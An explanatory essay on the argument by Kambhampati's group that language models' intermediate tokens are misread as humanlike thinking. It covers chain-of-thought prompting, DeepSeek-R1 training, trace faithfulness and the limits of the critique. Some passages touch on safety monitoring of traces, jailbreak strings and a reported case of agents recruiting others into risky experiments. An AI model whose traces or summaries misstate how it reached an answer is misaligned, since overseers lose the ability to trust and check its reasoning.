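# The argument against reading intermediate tokens as humanlike thinking

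## What intermediate tokens are and how they came to be called thinking

Intermediate tokens are the text that a language model generates after it receives a question and before it gives its final answer. A neutral word for the intermediate tokens of one response is a "trace". Some models, which their developers call reasoning models, generate pages of this text even for a simple question. Developers and many researchers call it "thinking", "reasoning" or a "chain of thought". Since April 2025, a group at Arizona State University led by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati has argued that these names are misleading. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) made this argument at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings. Other researchers find the names fair, or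 at least acceptable. Much of the disagreement is about how models come to produce this text and what it does once generated.

### One token at a time

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. In each forward pass, the model runs all the text so far through a fixed stack of layers and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text, and the process repeats. The model's parameters stay the same throughout, and anything a later pass gets from an earlier one is either in the text or computed from it.

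Any text before the answer is therefore part of the input that produces the answer. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) used this to let computation grow with the problem. A single forward pass performs a fixed amount of computation, but a model that first writes out its working runs more passes, and later passes can use the intermediate results in the text. The group trained models to write out addition step by step in what they called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, one line records that 9 + 7 gives the digit 6 with 1 to carry, and the next that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 with nothing to carry, followed by the answer, 86. The models trained on sums of up to eight digits. On sums of nine and ten digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while larger models with one did better than smaller ones. When the task was evaluating polynomials, a scratchpad raised a fine-tuned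 model's accuracy from 31.8% to 50.7%.

The word "scratchpad" compares the text to a sheet of paper. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a September 2026 survey, similarly describes the scratchpad as a persistent working memory that does nothing to constrain or validate the move from one step to the next. A model can generate a wrong line as easily as a right one, and later passes will still take the wrong line as input.

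### From "chain of thought" to "thinking"

A few weeks later, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared this working to a thought process in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They found that large models produced working without special training when eight solved examples, steps included, came before the question. On a set of school word problems, this more than doubled the largest models' scores. The researchers conceded that the resulting text looks like a solution and could be called one, but they preferred "chain of thought" because it "mimics a step-by-step thought process for arriving at the answer", and because explanations usually come after an answer. They also called the text an interpretable window into the model's behaviour, but added in brackets that nobody yet knew how to fully characterise the computation behind an answer.

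They also tested two more mundane explanations. To test whether the extra tokens helped only by adding computation, they had models print a row of dots in place of the working. To test whether the examples only activated relevant knowledge, they moved the working to after the answer. Both versions scored about the same as no working at all. For those models, which had examples in the prompt but no training in producing long traces, it mattered that the tokens were words and numbers and that they came before the answer.

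Simply telling a model to think step by step soon turned out to work too. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* traces this trick to a paper of May 2022 and describes o1 as a specialised extension of it. With o1, announced in September 2024, OpenAI trained the working into the model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 averaged 74% on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. The announcement states that o1 "thinks before it answers" and likens it to a person who thinks for a long time about a difficult question. It also uses "time spent thinking" as another name for test-time compute, the computation a model uses while responding, and so treats thinking as a measurable quantity.

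### Rewarding the answer

OpenAI did not publish its training recipe, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published one in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, and the simpler one, R1-Zero, is more relevant here.

Its starting point was a base model, meaning a network fresh from pretraining, in which it has learned to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers usually follow pretraining with fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. DeepSeek skipped that for R1-Zero and went straight to outcome-based reinforcement learning, which repeats the following cycle:

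1. The training program takes a question with a known answer and samples several responses from the current model, each a trace followed by an answer. DeepSeek's settings for a 32-billion-parameter version of R1-Zero specify 16 responses per question.
2. A rule-based checker compares each final answer with the reference. For a mathematics problem, a match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. For a programming problem, the checker runs the code against test cases.
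3. The program works out how each response did relative to its group. It subtracts the group's mean reward from the response's own reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. The program adjusts the parameters so that the tokens of responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those of responses with a negative advantage less so. Two further terms in the formula keep any single adjustment small and hold the model near a reference version of itself.

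Suppose 4 of 16 responses reach the right answer. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each successful response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the rewards don't differ, so there is nothing to learn from.

Nothing in this cycle scores the content of the trace. A response with a flawless derivation and one with pages of nonsense get the same +1.73 if both end in the right number. Training still changes the traces, because the adjustment covers every token of the response. A phrase that appears more often in successful responses than in failed ones tends to become more common, whether or not it contributed to the success.

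Besides accuracy, R1-Zero's training had one other reward, a format reward for putting the trace between opening and closing markers that contain the word "think". This reward did not depend on what the trace said. Training for DeepSeek's later model, R1, added a reward for keeping to one language, which affected the wording of the trace but did not assess whether its steps were right. In a trial on a small model, the language reward kept the language consistent, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores.

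### The "aha moment"

As first reported, R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and one of them became famous. The problem was to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The response squares the equation twice and reaches a fourth-degree polynomial. The next line is "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." After a proposal to go over the problem step by step, the response repeats the original equation and starts squaring again.

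A check was useful at that point because squaring an equation can add false solutions, and only one of the polynomial's four real roots solves the original problem. But Guo and colleagues printed the response only as far as the second round of squaring, so their paper does not show whether the restart led to anything new.

DeepSeek's researchers wrote that the model at this stage "learns to allocate more thinking time to a problem by reevaluating its initial approach". They called the episode an aha moment for themselves too, and a sign of what reinforcement learning can produce from the right incentives alone. Kambhampati's group rejects the inference that a model that prints "aha" has had a sudden realisation. The model may also have learned the phrase before reinforcement learning, since DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model's pretraining text contained a good deal of worked reasoning.

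The same pages established much of the vocabulary. The chart of R1-Zero's rising "thinking time" plots average response length. The paper uses "reflection" for passages in which the model goes back over earlier steps, and it describes such behaviour as arising spontaneously. For a revised version from January 2026, three experts drew up a list of reflective words, which included "wait", "mistake" and "check" as well as common words like "but" and "however". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The paper treats these counts as the frequency of reflective behaviour. If they are raw counts, as the wording suggests, some of the overall rise would come from longer responses, which contain more of every common word. The late rise of "wait" is harder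 to explain that way.

R1's humanlike voice comes from the data DeepSeek used to fine-tune it. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek had annotators rewrite some of them in a natural, conversational style, gave the rewrites to a model as examples for rewriting many more, and fine-tuned on the results. R1 tends to use "I", while R1-Zero tends to use "we" or no pronoun. DeepSeek said it rewrote the traces mainly to improve the user's experience, and conceded in the revised paper that the vivid patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and do not show humanlike intelligence.

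Even careful writers have adopted these terms. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) call R1's traces "thoughts" throughout *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, though they state in a footnote that they do not assume any likeness to human thoughts. They also warn that data curation and fine-tuning may explain much of what looks human in R1.

### Traces, summaries and tool calls

In one example of a raw trace, R1 is given a problem about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and the task is to find the total number of bolts. The trace reaches 3 within a few lines, then returns repeatedly to what "half that much" might refer to, with interjections such as "wait" and "hold on", before ending on 3. A tidy numbered solution with no expressions of doubt follows the closing marker. This second text is part of the answer and doesn't record the trace, much less the computation.

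Most users of commercial models see neither the raw trace nor anything close to it. OpenAI hid o1's traces and showed a model-generated summary instead. According to *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, July 2026), OpenAI has not published raw traces from its reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the same policy. When an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in geometry, in May 2026, the company released what it called a rewritten summary of the chain of thought. Two human experts had prepared it with the help of another model. A clear, sensible summary is therefore poor evidence that the trace behind it was either. The raw traces that outsiders can study come largely from open models such as R1, and researchers who spoke to the magazine accepted that negative findings on such models may not always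 apply to the newest commercial ones.

In a tool call, a model sends a command to an outside program, for example to search the web or run code, and gets a result back. Kambhampati and colleagues exclude both the command and the result from their argument because these must have a meaning outside the model. A search engine, for instance, has to be able to use the model's query.

### Four properties that a trace may or may not have

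People who call a trace "good reasoning" may mean any of four properties. A trace is *valid* if its steps follow the rules of the problem and lead to the stated answer. It is *faithful* if it correctly describes the computation that produced the answer. The model makes *causal use* of it if changing the trace changes the answer. It is *legible* if a human reader can follow it as ordinary language.

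In an invented problem, pens come in boxes of 12, and Maya buys 4 boxes and gives away 9 pens. The answer, the number of pens she has left, is 39. The table pairs some possible traces with what might be happening in the network.

| Trace | Computation in the network | Valid | Faithful | Causally used | Legible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12 × 4 = 48. 48 − 9 = 39." | Multiplies, then subtracts 9 from the written 48 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
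| "12 × 4 = 46. 46 − 9 = 37." | Multiplies wrongly, then subtracts 9 from the written 46 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "Count in twelves: 12, 24, 36, 48. 48 − 9 = 39." | Retrieves 12 × 4 = 48 as a single stored fact, then subtracts 9 from the written 48 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "12 × 4 = 48. 48 − 9 = 39." | Completes both steps while processing the question; the answer stays 39 whatever the trace contains | yes | yes | no | yes |
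| "BC E EI J DJ", with letters for digits (A = 0 to J = 9) | Multiplies, then subtracts 9 from the coded 48 | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each trace below the top row lacks exactly one property and has the other three, so no property follows from the rest. A trace can also reach a correct answer through incorrect steps. For example, "12 × 4 = 46, 46 − 9 = 39" contains two mistakes that cancel out. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had ended in correct answers and found that 48 were sound and 2 had reached the answer by coincidence.

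The properties also require different evidence. Anyone who knows arithmetic can check whether the pen traces are valid, and any reader can report whether they are legible. To test for causal use, a researcher can change the written 48 to 58 and see whether the answer changes to 49. Faithfulness is harder to test because the text alone doesn't show how the network computed the answer. The trace that counts in twelves would be faithful, with no change to its text, if the network did add up twelves.

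Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, distinguished between some of these properties when she spoke to Quanta Magazine. She said reasoning models do get better results, but the text is not necessarily faithful to what goes on inside the model, and much of it is not even useful: "You can actually take it out." In its earlier announcement of o1, OpenAI said a hidden chain of thought would let the company "read the mind" of the model, "assuming it is faithful and legible", but reported no test of either property.

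## The argument that the labels mislead

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that developers and researchers have mostly assumed that traces are faithful, and that words like "thinking" make this easy to assume. They say without qualification that calling intermediate tokens reasoning or thinking is wishful, has little concrete evidence to support it, and creates false confidence. They add that it "may be pushing the community into fruitless research directions".

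Kambhampati's group calls the labels "wishful" because they express a hope about language models and don't describe anything researchers have observed. The group cites experiments in which models improved after training on incorrect or irrelevant traces, and adds that no theory connects the meaning of a trace to the correctness of the answer. The one basic certainty is that text placed before the answer changes the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Even people who want to monitor traces for safety, such as Korbak and colleagues, call the opportunity to do so fragile, and Kambhampati's group treats this as a concession.

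The group worries about false confidence because people often ask these models questions they can't answer themselves, and may have no way to check the solution. A long trace full of apparent doubts and checks could then persuade them of a wrong answer. The group also criticizes research that makes traces easier to read in the belief that this makes models better, such as DeepSeek's effort to tidy up R1's traces. Coding scores fell slightly when DeepSeek tried a language reward, which gives this criticism a little support.

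OpenAI's decision to hide o1's traces is weak evidence that raw traces are not interpretable, though Kambhampati and colleagues treat it on their project page as an implicit admission of this. OpenAI said at the time that it hoped to learn about the model from those traces, and the position paper notes that companies cite proprietary reasons for hiding them. A company that found its traces very informative would also have a motive to keep them from competitors.

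### From the training method to the conclusion

The core of the case runs from how models learn to produce traces to what a reader may infer from them:

1. Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a response for its final answer. It puts no direct pressure on the trace to be correct or to describe the model's computation.
2. Pretraining text includes a great deal of human working, with its hesitations and exclamations, and language models imitate the style of the text they learn from.
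3. A model can therefore produce humanlike working whether or not the words do for the model what they do for a person. Human style is no evidence of human function.
4. Where a program can check every step, models often give correct answers after invalid traces.
5. So, without further evidence, nobody should read a trace as a record of the reasoning that produced the answer.

The claim about training depends on the word "direct", because answer-only rewards can indirectly improve the content of traces. If a network reads the 48 in the pen problem from its own trace and subtracts 9 from it, responses with a wrong number in that place will fail more often, so the reward will favour the right number even though the checker never examines it. The group can still say that training favours whatever text helps, and that helpful text need not be correct or mean anything to a reader.

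The claim about invalid traces is harder to establish for a model like R1. Kambhampati's group complains that R1 can produce over 30 pages of text for a small problem, and that very few evaluations check more than the final answer. The group instead studied models that had learned to imitate the step-by-step records of search algorithms, because a program can check such records line by line. Some traces contained impossible steps, such as removing an item from a list that did not contain it, but still ended in the right answer. The test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems, so unfamiliar problems do not explain the impossible steps.

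Concluding that an invalid trace is also unfaithful requires a further inference. If the written steps don't lead to the answer but the answer is right, the network probably found it some other way. That inference is reasonable when a trace is full of impossible steps, but less so when two errors cancel out or when no later step depended on the faulty one.

The group also warns against confusing a trace with an explanation written afterwards, such as the summaries that OpenAI shows in place of o1's traces. Psychologists have long known that people's explanations of their own actions are often rationalisations, and the group sees no reason to trust a model's after-the-fact explanations more.

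### Imitated routines and the word "aha"

Kambhampati's group argues that a model could produce "hmm" and "wait" without doing what people do when they say them. The group compares these words to "cultural routines", habits that people pick up by imitating those around them, and its position paper cites a book on child development by the psychologist Alison Gopnik. A small child who has watched adults might rub her chin and say "hmm" before choosing a biscuit. She has learned what the gesture looks like and when to make it, but nobody can tell from the gesture alone whether she is weighing up the biscuits. A language model could pick up "hmm" in the same way, since it is trained on far more written hesitation than any child has seen chin-rubbing.

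Children also learn long division by imitation, and they can use it to get correct answers. A phrase isn't meaningless just because a model learned it by copying. The comparison supports only the narrower claim that a trace's style isn't evidence for or against humanlike thinking.

The group has a more specific argument about "aha", based on how a model generates text. A person who says "aha" is usually reporting that a solution has just come to mind for a problem that had looked impossible. In a model, the only difference between the forward pass that produces "aha" and the next pass is one more token of input, the "aha" itself, so there is no sudden shift in an inner state to report. On their project page, Kambhampati and colleagues therefore say that claims of "aha moments" are extraordinary and need extraordinary evidence.

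This is a good argument against picturing a mind behind the text that has a revelation between one word and the next, but it leaves two other possibilities open. The pass that made "aha" probable may have detected something in the earlier text, such as a contradiction between two lines. The "aha" token may also make a large difference to what follows, as adding "not" to a sentence can. Experiments are needed to test whether either happens in practice.

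### Wishful mnemonics

The charge that such labels are wishful goes back at least to 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott published *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976), a critique of his own field. He was proud of AI's willingness to explore weird ideas, but he objected to how programmers named parts of their programs. They used names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL, and the names took the place of an argument that the code fit them. A mnemonic is a name chosen to help a programmer remember what a piece of code is for, and McDermott called these mnemonics wishful because they named an ability that the programmer only hoped the code had.

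McDermott's best-known example is a program whose main loop, the block of instructions it repeats, is named UNDERSTAND. The computer runs the same instructions whatever the loop is called, but readers of the program, and especially its author, may come to believe that it understands something. His remedy was to rename the loop "G0034" and see whether anyone could still argue that G0034 implements some part of understanding. Until someone does, a programmer who uses the suggestive name is assuming what has yet to be shown.

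McDermott applied the same test to programs that stored knowledge as a network of labelled points. *Truly Part of You*, an essay on the rationality website Read the Sequences, describes a network that links HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND to represent the fact that happiness is a state of mind. The network appears to contain this knowledge only because the reader understands the English labels. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program contains only a link between HAPPINESS and G1073, which McDermott thought looked "much more dubious".

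Melanie Mitchell (2021) revived the criticism before reasoning models existed. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* lists "wishful mnemonics" among four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI. Mitchell found them in the terms "neural network" and "machine learning" and in the names of tests. When models beat the human score on a benchmark with "language understanding" in its name, headlines said that machines understood language better than people, though the benchmark covered only a narrow version of that skill. She argued that such words mislead the public and journalists even if experts use them as shorthand and know what they mean, and that they can unconsciously shape how the experts themselves see their systems.

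McDermott's test is easy to apply to "thinking tokens" and "reasoning traces." If DeepSeek had reported that R1-Zero's "G0034 length" grew during training, readers would have asked what G0034 does instead of concluding that the model was learning to think for longer. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that "A fake theory is worse than admitting that we don't have a theory."

The parallel has limits. McDermott was attacking programmers who wrote the loop themselves and could read every line of it, whereas nobody wrote the procedure that a reasoning model follows. Their programs also often achieved little, while reasoning models do solve hard problems, and the dispute is over how. The name of a loop had no effect on what an old program did, but a language model takes words as input, so the "think" in the markers around R1-Zero's traces could have influenced what the model wrote between them.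 Renaming the markers would therefore test whether the word affects the output, as well as guard against reading too much into it.

### Approximate retrieval

Before reasoning models appeared, Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, described what language models do instead of reasoning as "universal approximate retrieval". A database returns an exact copy of a stored record, whereas a language model builds a likely continuation word by word from patterns in an enormous body of text. It therefore isn't guaranteed to reproduce even text it has seen, and it mixes pieces of different sources. In his account, this mixing explains both the apparent creativity of language models and their false statements.

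Correct answers alone can't show whether a system is retrieving or reasoning. Kambhampati compares the problem to the interview question about why manhole covers are round, which may have revealed something about the first candidate who heard it but now mostly reveals who has studied lists of interview questions. His group gave GPT-4 planning problems from the Blocks World, a classic test in which a program must find a sequence of moves that stacks blocks in a required order. GPT-4 solved about 30% of them. The researchers then replaced the names of the objects and actions with obscure ones, without changing the logic of the problems. The new names didn't affect ordinary planning programs, but GPT-4's score collapsed, as one would expect if it had been relying on familiar words.

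GPT-4 did not produce long traces like those of o1 and R1, so the collapse provides little evidence about those models. Kambhampati has still extended his account to them. In a July 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, he placed what they do between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He finds it implausible that a model would describe its reasoning step by step before giving the solution, because the way these models learn makes describing the reasoning much harder than guessing the solution. He compared the trace to words that people mumble to jog their memory. Related words may help, but it hardly matters which words they are as long as they bring something useful to mind.

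Kambhampati's group credits reasoning models' improvement over their predecessors to the checker used in training, which picks out the correct solutions that a base model already produces among many wrong ones. Training, the group says, partly "compiles" the checker's signal into the model. The model then needs fewer attempts and can handle problems that take more steps, up to a limit that Kambhampati calls the inference horizon. He told the magazine that newer models have extended this limit, but that most of the time they probably haven't learned the general procedure for solving the problem.

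Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, disagrees. He told Quanta Magazine that a well-known demonstration of such a limit by Apple researchers reflected a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. New mathematics is also hard to explain as retrieval. When OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem, no finished solution existed for it to retrieve. Kambhampati was impressed by the result and speaks of models "stitching together" plausible solutions that something else can verify. But if retrieval includes combining known steps into a new proof, it includes much of what mathematicians call reasoning, and the distinction between the two becomes much less sharp.

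### Traces as prompt augmentations

The position paper's own suggestion about what traces do is more modest and more precise. It treats them as prompt augmentations, extra text that makes a correct answer more likely to follow. The group states the underlying assumption as an inequality. For a given task T, there is some augmentation PA such that

Pr(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > Pr(Sol(LLM(T), T))

T is the text of the task, and PA is the added text. LLM(x) is what the model generates from input x. Sol(y, T) checks, with the help of a verifier, whether the output y contains a solution to T. Pr is the probability that the check succeeds. In plain words, for each task, some text could be added to the question that would make the model more likely to solve it.

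The inequality doesn't show how to find the right addition, which the group calls the big question. One attempt is an instruction to think step by step, which uses the same words for every task. Another is a set of solved examples. A reasoning model goes further because it produces a different addition for each task. The ideal would be a function that takes any task and returns an addition that works for it. On this hypothesis, training on traces or on rewards approximates that function.

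A little probability theory shows why the added text could drift away from ordinary meaning. A reasoning model's chance of solving a task is an average over all the traces it might generate:

Pr(correct | T) = Σ Pr(PA | T) × Pr(correct | T + PA)

The sum runs over the possible traces. The first factor is the chance that the model generates a particular trace, and the second is the chance that it answers correctly after that trace. Suppose a model has only two possible traces for some task and generates each half the time. It answers correctly 60% of the time after a clean derivation and 80% of the time after a jumble of half-sentences, so its overall score is 70%. Outcome-based reinforcement learning will tend to make the jumble more common. If the derivation disappears, the score rises to 80%, and the traces no longer make sense to a reader.

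If the percentages were swapped, the same training would favour the derivation. A correct derivation is a prompt augmentation, and so is a note that gives the answer. The inequality is therefore compatible with traces that work because of what they mean, so it can't settle the dispute. It does show that training could succeed without meaningful traces.

Kambhampati's group argues that useful additions need not be readable. As evidence, it cites research on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training. Some jailbreaks are strings of characters that mean nothing to people but reliably change what a model does. The group also cites models that pass vectors of numbers, instead of words, from one step to the next. It suggests that a trace may help by bringing an unfamiliar problem closer to the problems the model saw in training, in which case a long trace would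 not necessarily mean a hard problem. The group calls this hypothesis speculative. Jailbreaks show that unreadable text can steer a model, but they don't show that the readable text in ordinary traces works the same way.

Based on this hypothesis, the group proposes that a second model could write the additions for the first, using any tokens, with no requirement to sound human. Reinforcement learning like that used to train AlphaZero at chess and Go could then develop a private language of intermediate tokens, judged only by whether they improve the answers. The group says this was its original guess about how o1 worked.

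### What the group recommends

Kambhampati and colleagues ask other researchers to:

- write "intermediate tokens" or "derivational traces" in place of "thoughts" or "reasoning traces", and say that a model is generating intermediate tokens, not that it is thinking;
- train intermediate tokens for performance alone, and build separate systems to explain answers to users;
- demand evidence of a causal link when a paper presents traces as an insight into a model, since a trace can be plausible to a reader without one;
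- score traces and answers separately, so that a correct answer can't hide a bad trace;
- treat stories of "aha moments" and emergent reasoning with scepticism;
- spend less on making raw traces readable and more on external verifiers, formal solvers and explanation systems that come with guarantees.

"Intermediate tokens" does better on McDermott's test than the other replacement term, "derivational trace", because it describes only where the text appears. A derivation is a series of steps that leads to a result, so "derivational trace" still suggests that the answer came from the steps. The group means "derivational trace" as a neutral term for the working shown by people, formal solvers and language models.

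The advice on verifiers goes back to a design the group calls LLM-Modulo. In *Position: LLMs Can't Plan*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed pairing a language model, as a source of ideas and approximate knowledge, with external programs that check its output. The model proposes a plan, a verifier tests it against the rules of the problem and reports any faults, and the model tries again. A plan that passes is correct because the verifier is sound, whatever the trace contains. The position paper applies this idea to safety-critical uses, where it recommends that a third party verify solutions and decisions until there is more than circumstantial evidence that traces correspond to internal computation. The method works best where a sound verifier exists, and Kambhampati has pointed out that nobody can write one for a task such as improving an essay.

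### Changes since 2025

The position paper has changed since the group first circulated it. The version presented at NeurIPS 2025, another of the field's main conferences, has ten authors. The 2026 version has nine and thanks the tenth, Atharva Gundawar, for early discussions. In 2025 Kambhampati and colleagues wrote that the usual names implicitly anthropomorphise the model. In 2026 they wrote that the names anthropomorphise the traces, and they also criticised the idea that a trace offers the user an interpretable window into the model's thinking. The paper now targets a more exact claim about what people can learn from a piece of text.

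The 2026 version also has more supporting material. It cites the group's own studies of trace length and of the false trust that explanations can create, which are absent from the references of an earlier 2025 text. It also responds to researchers who hope to monitor traces for safety, and discusses agents that call outside tools. The earlier text cited the physicist Richard Feynman's "Cargo Cult Science", a lecture about research that copies the outward form of science but lacks its substance. The 2026 references omit that lecture and add Gopnik's book on children.

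The group has softened its conclusion. In 2025 it called the labels "actively harmful" because they create false trust and keep researchers from understanding how models work. In the 2026 abstract it still calls the practice dangerous, but it now concludes that intermediate tokens may have a meaning people can interpret, though they don't necessarily have one.

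## What the argument does not claim

Kambhampati and colleagues agree with their opponents that reasoning models work. They write in their position paper that the benefit of intermediate tokens to performance is "beyond dispute", though the reasons for it are less clear. They also accept some humanlike metaphors as harmless, but not "reasoning" and "thinking".

Kambhampati's argument does not deny that models can produce impressive answers. When Quanta Magazine asked him about OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem, he said, "We are in wondrous times." He said he sounds negative only because everyone else is "way too positive", and he criticised the habit of claiming abilities for a model now because they might become real later. The mathematician Noga Alon called the solution an outstanding achievement in comments that OpenAI published alongside it. Kambhampati can agree with Alon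 without giving up any of his argument, because Alon was judging the model's answer, the proof, and not its trace.

### Meaning is possible but not guaranteed

Kambhampati's group concedes that a trace may have a readable meaning, but suggests in the position paper that any such meaning could be a "fortuitous coincidence". The model may be reproducing explanations like those in its training data without carrying out the computation they describe. The group adds that users can't rely on readable passages to decide how far to trust an answer. It also expects that even accidental readability might fade as developers do more outcome-based reinforcement learning.

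One model with useful but meaningless traces is enough to show that traces *need not* be meaningful, but it doesn't show how often they are meaningless. The group's claim therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who reads a trace as a record of reasoning, without showing that such readings are usually mistaken. Some of the group's advice depends on how often they are. For example, training traces for performance alone does little harm if their meaning is an accident, but a good deal if that meaning is often informative.

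### Research, tool calls and summaries

In the introduction, the group limits its criticism to "ascribing end user interpretability to intermediate tokens". The end user here is someone who reads a trace to understand or judge an answer. The group exempts research into why and how the tokens help the model itself, such as work by Paul Bogdan and colleagues on which steps in a trace matter. In a footnote, the group guesses that the tokens are a scaffold the model uses to fit itself to the solutions.

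The exempted research, into what the tokens do for the model, could also change what a user may conclude from them. The group wants evidence "beyond circumstantial" that traces correspond to internal computation, and this research is the most likely source of it. If researchers looked inside a network and found that it uses the written 48 in the pen problem, they would learn how the trace helps the model, and also that a user who took the line at face value was right.

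Kambhampati's group does not apply its argument to the tool calls of agents, which are models that act through outside programs. It describes tool calls as commitments, because an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file may not be able to undo it. The group also objects to researchers using "thinking traces" for everything in an agent's record. For example, Ríos-García and colleagues argued in 2026 that AI systems doing scientific work reach their answers without being faithful to their reasoning traces, but Kambhampati's group points out that the "traces" in that study were tool calls and their results.

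A single investigation can involve both intermediate tokens and messages that agents send to one another. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into the raw traces of a large group of interacting agents. METR reported that agents had recruited others into risky experiments, and that one agent's trace included a passage about sacrificing its own success for the good of the group. An agent can only recruit another by sending something the other can use, so the reasoning about tool calls should also apply to recruitment messages. The passage about sacrifice consists of intermediate tokens, so the criticism applies to it in full.

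One of the best-known defences of the word "reasoning" cites a summary, which the argument exempts. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought behind the unit distance proof, that anyone could look at it, and that the model reasons as a human would. OpenAI called the document an "abridged version" in its announcement. Kambhampati's group is writing about unfiltered text, so the document can neither support nor refute the group's position.

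### Logic or likeness to people

Kambhampati and colleagues write in the introduction to their position paper that their "main argument is not about" humanlike reasoning, which they consider hard to pin down, although the word "anthropomorphise" in the title seems to promise an argument about whether traces resemble human thought. They ask whether the question and the trace together lead to the answer "in some logical way", and say that the studies they survey checked this rigorously and found the logic lacking.

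The change makes the argument much easier to test. A program can check whether each step in a maze search follows the rules, but there is no agreed test for humanlike thought. It also means the evidence doesn't directly support the title's objection to humanlike terms. A route-planning program's log leads logically to its route, but few people would call it humanlike. A student who makes two mistakes that cancel out has worked in a very human way, but her steps don't justify her answer. Whether a trace is valid is therefore not evidence of whether a model works like a person. If every trace proved valid and the model used it, the group would have to give up its main argument but could still object to reading "aha" as a sudden insight. Its case against humanlike terms has to rest on other grounds, such as the comparison with imitated routines and the worry about false confidence.

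The question about logic also has two parts: whether the steps are valid, and whether the model uses them to reach its answer. The programs in the surveyed studies check only the first. Kambhampati and colleagues say they mean more than a change in the probabilities of the next tokens, but even a perfect derivation affects the answer only by changing those probabilities. The second part therefore depends on whether that change follows the meaning of the text. If it does, altering the written 48 in the pen problem would alter the answer to match. Checking the original trace line by line can't show whether this happens.

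### Where the wording goes further

The group sometimes goes beyond the limits it sets on its own claims. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues report the group's experiments with search records, for which they trained small models on mazes. They write in the conclusion that intermediate tokens "do not have end-user interpretability/semantics". In the next sentence they say they mean only that the tokens don't have to have interpretable meaning, not that they never can.

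The two sentences conflict, and the paper's results support the second. When a model trained on correct traces solved mazes of the kind it had trained on, 97.7% of its traces were valid. For a model trained on another kind of maze, the figure was 81.1%. Anyone who knew the search algorithm could have followed the valid traces step by step. Valmeekam and colleagues may have meant that users can't rely on the traces' meaning, which their results support.

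The position paper has the same problem. In its section on meaning, the group rejects the "false idea that derivational traces are semantically meaningful" without adding "always" or "necessarily". One version of the paper also recommends that researchers stop "assuming (or looking for)" such meaning. Only the advice not to assume it follows from the group's concession. If some traces have meaning and others don't, researchers have a good reason to find out which do.

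Puduppully and colleagues draw more careful conclusions, although Kambhampati and two members of his group are among the paper's six authors. They checked the traces that models produced for artificial school mathematics problems, and they describe their conclusions as "deliberately narrower" than the claim that chain of thought doesn't matter. They write that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the model. They add that their experiments don't measure whether a trace is a faithful record, and that results from their small models don't show anything directly about the most advanced systems.

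They also write that "trace semantics matter for generalization", because models trained on correct traces did far better on longer problems than models trained on irrelevant or heavily scrambled ones. Valmeekam and colleagues had concluded from the mazes that a model can perform well without meaningful traces. Together, the two papers suggest that the importance of a trace's meaning depends on the task. The papers also differ in tone on safety monitoring, the practice of reading traces for signs of bad behaviour. In the position paper, Kambhampati's group says the ability to monitor models this way "may well be only illusory", while Puduppully and colleagues don't dispute that it can be useful even with imperfect traces. They warn that a correct answer and a plausible trace aren't enough to justify trusting the trace's content, especially on problems harder than those in training.

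### Common misreadings

Some accounts of the critique drop its qualifications. The Decoder's *Researchers say AI's "chains of thought" are not signs of human-like reasoning*, which covers an earlier version of the position paper, reports that intermediate tokens "lack any real semantic content or algorithmic meaning". The group's less careful sentences can be read this way, but its stated position is that the tokens aren't guaranteed to have meaning. The article also attributes to the group the view that reasoning models "aren't actually 'thinking'". That is a claim about the models, whereas the group's argument is about how to read the text they generate. A model could reason well inside its network and generate a trace that reflected none of that reasoning, so the group's warning about the trace could be correct even if the model was thinking.

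The Decoder also reports that R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese, outperformed the more readable R1. This comparison is poor evidence about readability because DeepSeek changed much more than readability between the two models. DeepSeek's small trial of a language reward is better evidence.

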